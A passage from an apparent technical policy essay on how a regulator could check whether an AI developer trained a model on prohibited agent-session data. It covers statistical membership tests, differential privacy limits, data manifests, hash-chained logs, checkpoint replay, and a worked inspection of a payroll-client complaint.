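where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and *n* is the number of pairs. In the OLMo 2 experiment, *s* was 0.0309 and training once on a document had an average effect of 0.0221 per token. With 5 pairs, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.034, so a null result would be weak evidence even if the suspicion was that the developer had trained on all the documents once. With 100 pairs, it falls to 0.0077.

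The developer may have trained on only some of the suspect sessions, which dilutes the average effect. With 100 pairs, the smallest detectable effect is 0.0077, about 35% of the full effect of 0.0221. The test would therefore probably detect training on 35 of the 100 sessions but could easily miss training on 10. If the developer had used 1% of a large collection, the regulator would need about 120,000 pairs. These figures assume the nearly identical reference model from that experiment. A regulator with a poorer reference would need many more pairs.

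A report of a negative result should also specify the training method, because loss tests can miss training by reward. The regulator can check whether the test detects each method the developer uses by having the developer train a few test copies on known sessions with that method and run the same test on them. If the test finds the sessions in only 2 of 10 copies, a negative result for the deployed model is weak evidence that it was not trained on prohibited sessions.

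*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* is a good example of how to report a small difference. When its experiments added more noise to training to better protect individual records, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark changed by −0.57 points, with an interval from −1.19 to 0.06. The paper therefore reports a possible loss of up to 1.2 points instead of claiming no loss. An audit report could similarly state how many sessions the developer might have used without the test detecting it.

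### What differential privacy can guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much the presence of any one record can change the outcome of training. The guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, so it covers every possible test, including those nobody has invented yet. It has two parameters, ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger protection. For any membership test,

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta.$$

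Developers choose a very small δ, so ε does most of the work. The table gives the limit at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

With ε = 1, no test can catch more than about 2.7% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. With ε = 8, the same calculation gives 2,981%, so it sets no limit at that false-positive rate and starts to limit detection only at rates below about 0.03%. A regulator therefore learns very little from a developer's statement that it trained "with differential privacy" unless the developer also states ε.

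*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, from October 2026, provides the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Each protected record is a whole task, including everything the model writes in response. In each update, the algorithm selects tasks at random and has the model attempt each one eight times. It combines the eight attempts into one gradient *g*ᵢ for task *i*, limits the gradient's length to *C*, and adds random noise *z*:

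$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I).$$

*S* is the set of selected tasks, *m* is their expected number and σ sets the amount of noise. If the payroll task's gradient has length 5*C*, the algorithm shrinks it to *C*. Adding or removing the task can then move the sum by at most *C*, and the noise partly hides that change. Limiting each attempt separately would let one task move the sum by up to 8*C*, so the same protection would require eight times as much noise.

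The experiments used adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 7,000 training problems per subject. A control received the same private training without the reward signal. At ε = 8, the reward signal added 2.65 points of accuracy on the MATH benchmark and 3.24 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Private training kept 85% and 90% of the gains from ordinary reward training on those benchmarks, but only 45% on a set of common-sense questions. Increasing the noise to the level needed for ε = 1 produced the −0.57-point change on MATH. For some tasks, a guarantee strong enough to be informative might therefore be possible with an acceptable loss of accuracy, though nobody has shown this for large agents trained over thousands of updates.

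Repeated experiences weaken the guarantee. If the payroll client contributed *k* records, the limit for detecting them as a group is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta.$$

At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit on the detection rate rises from 2.7% for one record to about 20% for three, and disappears at five. A developer could avoid this by treating all of a client's sessions as one record and capping their combined gradient, but the model would then learn less from each session.

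A strong differential privacy guarantee shows that including any one session could have changed the model only slightly, but not that the developer left the sessions out. It also makes a violation harder for a regulator to detect. If a thousand clients had the same export rejected, the model could still learn from their sessions to pad the field. A rule's drafters would have to decide whether training on the sessions under such a guarantee is an exception or a violation.

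The regulator would also have to verify the developer's claim about how strong the protection is. A test of the model can show that the protection is weaker than claimed, but can't prove that it is as strong as claimed. The proof assumes that the developer set the noise correctly and kept the random numbers secret, and it doesn't cover earlier trial runs used to choose the settings. An inspector would need those random numbers to repeat the training. The developer could share them with the inspector in confidence, but publishing them would void the guarantee.

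### Training records and replay

A data manifest lists every item used in training. Each entry should include a hash of the item, the session it came from and the step that used it. If an AI model edited the payroll session or extracted a lesson from it, the manifest should link the new text to the original. The new text would have a different hash from the client's copy, so without that link the inspector would find no match.

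The developer can commit to the manifest before training by combining all the hashes into a tree and giving the regulator the single hash at the top. For a collection the size of SkillCore's, with 3,352,057 sessions, the developer can then prove that an item is in the manifest by supplying 22 more hashes. If the manifest is sorted, the developer can also prove that an item is absent by showing that the entries that would come just before and after it are next to each other. However, the developer may still have trained on an item that is absent from the manifest.

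Hash-chained logs protect the history of events. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one:

$$h_i=\mathrm{Hash}(h_{i-1},\text{entry}_i).$$

Changing an old log entry changes every later hash, so a developer that sends the regulator the latest hash each day can't quietly rewrite last month's log. The developer could still fail to record an event when it happened. Khanna's bill addresses part of this problem with independent auditors inside laboratories and criminal penalties for disabling logging, as Stan reports.

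Memory-store access logs show which systems read the stored sessions. An agent normally retrieves a few notes at a time, so a regulator would have reason to ask why a training server copied 40,000 sessions in one night. The copy might be for a backup or debugging. An access log with no suspicious entries is only weak evidence of compliance, because the developer's usage logs may also contain the same sessions.

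An inspector can use intermediate checkpoints to test the manifest itself. In this test, called replay, the inspector starts from one saved checkpoint, trains on the items that the manifest lists for the next steps, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If hidden data changed the weights during those steps, the two should differ. The inspector also needs the optimizer state, the exact code and the random numbers. For reward training, the developer must also supply the saved attempts and their scores.

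The OLMo 2 experiment shows that an outside team can repeat a real training stage from good records. Banaei and colleagues had the starting checkpoint, the optimizer state and the data order for all 23,852 updates. Both runs saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, so replaying one interval would take about 4% of the compute for the full run. Rounding differences between machines grow over many updates, so the inspector should replay short intervals and not require an exact match. Before comparing, the inspector should measure how much two honest replays differ.

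Storing checkpoints requires fewer resources than replay. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The optimizer's running averages and a more precise copy of the weights take another 96 gigabytes, so each checkpoint takes 112 gigabytes. Twenty-four checkpoints would take about 2.7 terabytes.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Cost |
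|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Which items the developer declared | Items left out of the manifest | Low, with about 107 megabytes of hashes for SkillCore's collection |
| Hash-chained log | That nobody has rewritten earlier entries | Events that nobody logged | Low |
| Memory-store access log | That a training system read certain sessions | What the system did with them, and copies elsewhere | Low if the store already keeps logs |
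| Intermediate checkpoints | The state of the model at each stage | Which data caused the changes | Moderate |
| Replay of sampled steps | That the declared data explain the change in the weights | Steps not sampled, and differences small enough to pass as rounding | High |

Replay is the best answer to data left out of the manifest, but it is reliable only for the steps the inspector repeats. If *h* of *M* intervals used hidden data and the inspector replays *s* of them at random, the chance of including at least one is

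$$1-\binom{M-h}{s}\bigg/\binom{M}{s}.$$

If an inspector replays 5 of 24 training intervals chosen at random, the chance of including at least one affected by hidden data is 80% if the data affected 6 intervals and 21% if the data affected only one. The inspector should choose the intervals only after the developer has committed to the manifest and checkpoints.

The chain of checkpoints must also start with the model registered before the update and end with the one serving users. Otherwise, the developer could have trained on the sessions before or after the recorded run. The records also need to cover any teacher, reward model or data-generating model used. An inspector might replay an update exactly from a manifest of synthetic exercises without learning that another model had written them from the payroll notes.

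### Is the rule enforceable?

Supporters of the prohibition can argue that enforcement doesn't have to catch every stolen session. A developer gains little from training on one payroll repair, and training on millions of sessions, which would help it much more, leaves evidence in many places. Access logs record the copying, statistical tests can combine weak traces from many sessions, and employees know about the project. Tax authorities similarly rely on declarations, random inspections and penalties for false records, without seeing every transaction.

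Random replay could deter a developer even when each inspection is likely to miss the violation. Suppose a developer hides data in one of 24 intervals in each of four updates, and an inspector replays five intervals from each update. The inspector has a 61% chance of replaying at least one interval that contains hidden data. Penalties for missing or false records would also help, because the regulator could impose them without proving what the model had learned.

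The prohibition may be hard to enforce because the developer writes the manifest, runs the logging software and controls the computers, so a dishonest developer has many chances to leave something out before an inspector arrives. The regulator's independent tests are weakest for single records and for learning by reward or distillation, which developers are likely to use for agents. Replay could expose more, but repeating even a fifth of every large training run would be expensive. A national regulator may also have no power over a foreign developer or over someone who privately trains an openly available model.

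It is also hard to define which data the prohibition should cover, because developers have legitimate reasons to use bug reports, ratings and usage statistics from agent sessions. A ban on everything derived from a session will be hard to follow, and every update may technically violate it. If the rule bans only the original transcripts, a developer could obey it and still train most of the useful experience into the model's weights.

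These objections are strongest against a broad rule on agent memories that relies on outside testing. They are much weaker against a ban on any weight change, which an inspector can enforce mainly with hashes and attestation. A rule about specified clients lies between the two. A regulator can realistically enforce it if developers must keep linked records before training, or if clients have planted markers. But a client who comes forward afterward with one ordinary transcript will probably have no case without the developer's records.

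### A worked inspection

Suppose the payroll client complains that its agent pads the employee-number field even with the memory store disconnected. The regulator should begin with inexpensive tests that could settle the case early.

Under a ban on any change to the weights while the agent is in use, the inspection has three steps:

1. The client runs the inexpensive output tests through the API. A lasting change justifies an inspection.
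2. The inspector hashes every registered file, including adapters and trained prompt tokens, and compares the results with the January list. This takes minutes or hours.
3. If the files match, the inspector uses hardware attestation to check that the server has loaded them, and that no learned state survives from one session to the next.

A changed file proves a violation unless it is a registered quantized copy. If everything matches, the padding must come from something other than a change in the weights, such as a note that still reaches the agent.

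A ban on training with agent memories requires more work:

1. The inspector searches the manifest for the product's tool names and log formats, and reads a random sample of items. If 1% of the items came from agent sessions, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time.
2. The access logs show whether training systems read large parts of the memory store.
3. If the regulator planted markers through ordinary accounts before the update, it checks how the model ranks them. This takes a few thousand requests or less.
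4. Comparing the checkpoints may reveal a theme, such as the product's error messages, that nothing in the manifest explains.
5. The inspector runs matched loss tests and task tests on a large set of sessions, and reports the smallest detectable effect for each.
6. If the records and the tests disagree, the inspector replays randomly chosen intervals, including the stages that produced lessons, rewards or synthetic examples.

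The search and the sample can only find items the developer declared, so the inspection continues even if they find none. A successful replay is much stronger evidence of compliance, but only for the intervals the inspector chose.

If the rule protects only the payroll client's memories, the inspector can start with that client's session identifiers. A manifest entry that links a training item to one of those sessions proves the violation. Without such an entry, the regulator might start from a 5% chance that the developer used the sessions anyway. If the client had planted a marker, and the test for it detects 40% of violations with a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result would raise the chance to 68%. The inspector could then run a matched loss test that detects 80% of violations with a 5% false-positive rate. A second positive result would raise the chance to 97%.

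This calculation assumes that the two tests produce false alarms independently. That is reasonable because a false alarm from the marker depends on the client's random draw, while one from the loss test depends mostly on how well the sessions match. The assumption is less safe for negative results, because both tests could miss training by reward for the same reason. If both are negative, the inspector should also test the agent on the client's tasks and ask it for details that appeared only in the client's sessions.

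The most expensive step is to repeat the update several times without the client's sessions, keeping everything else unchanged. If the deployed model always pads the field and none of the repeated models do, the regulator has good evidence that the developer used the sessions and that the sessions changed how the agent behaves.
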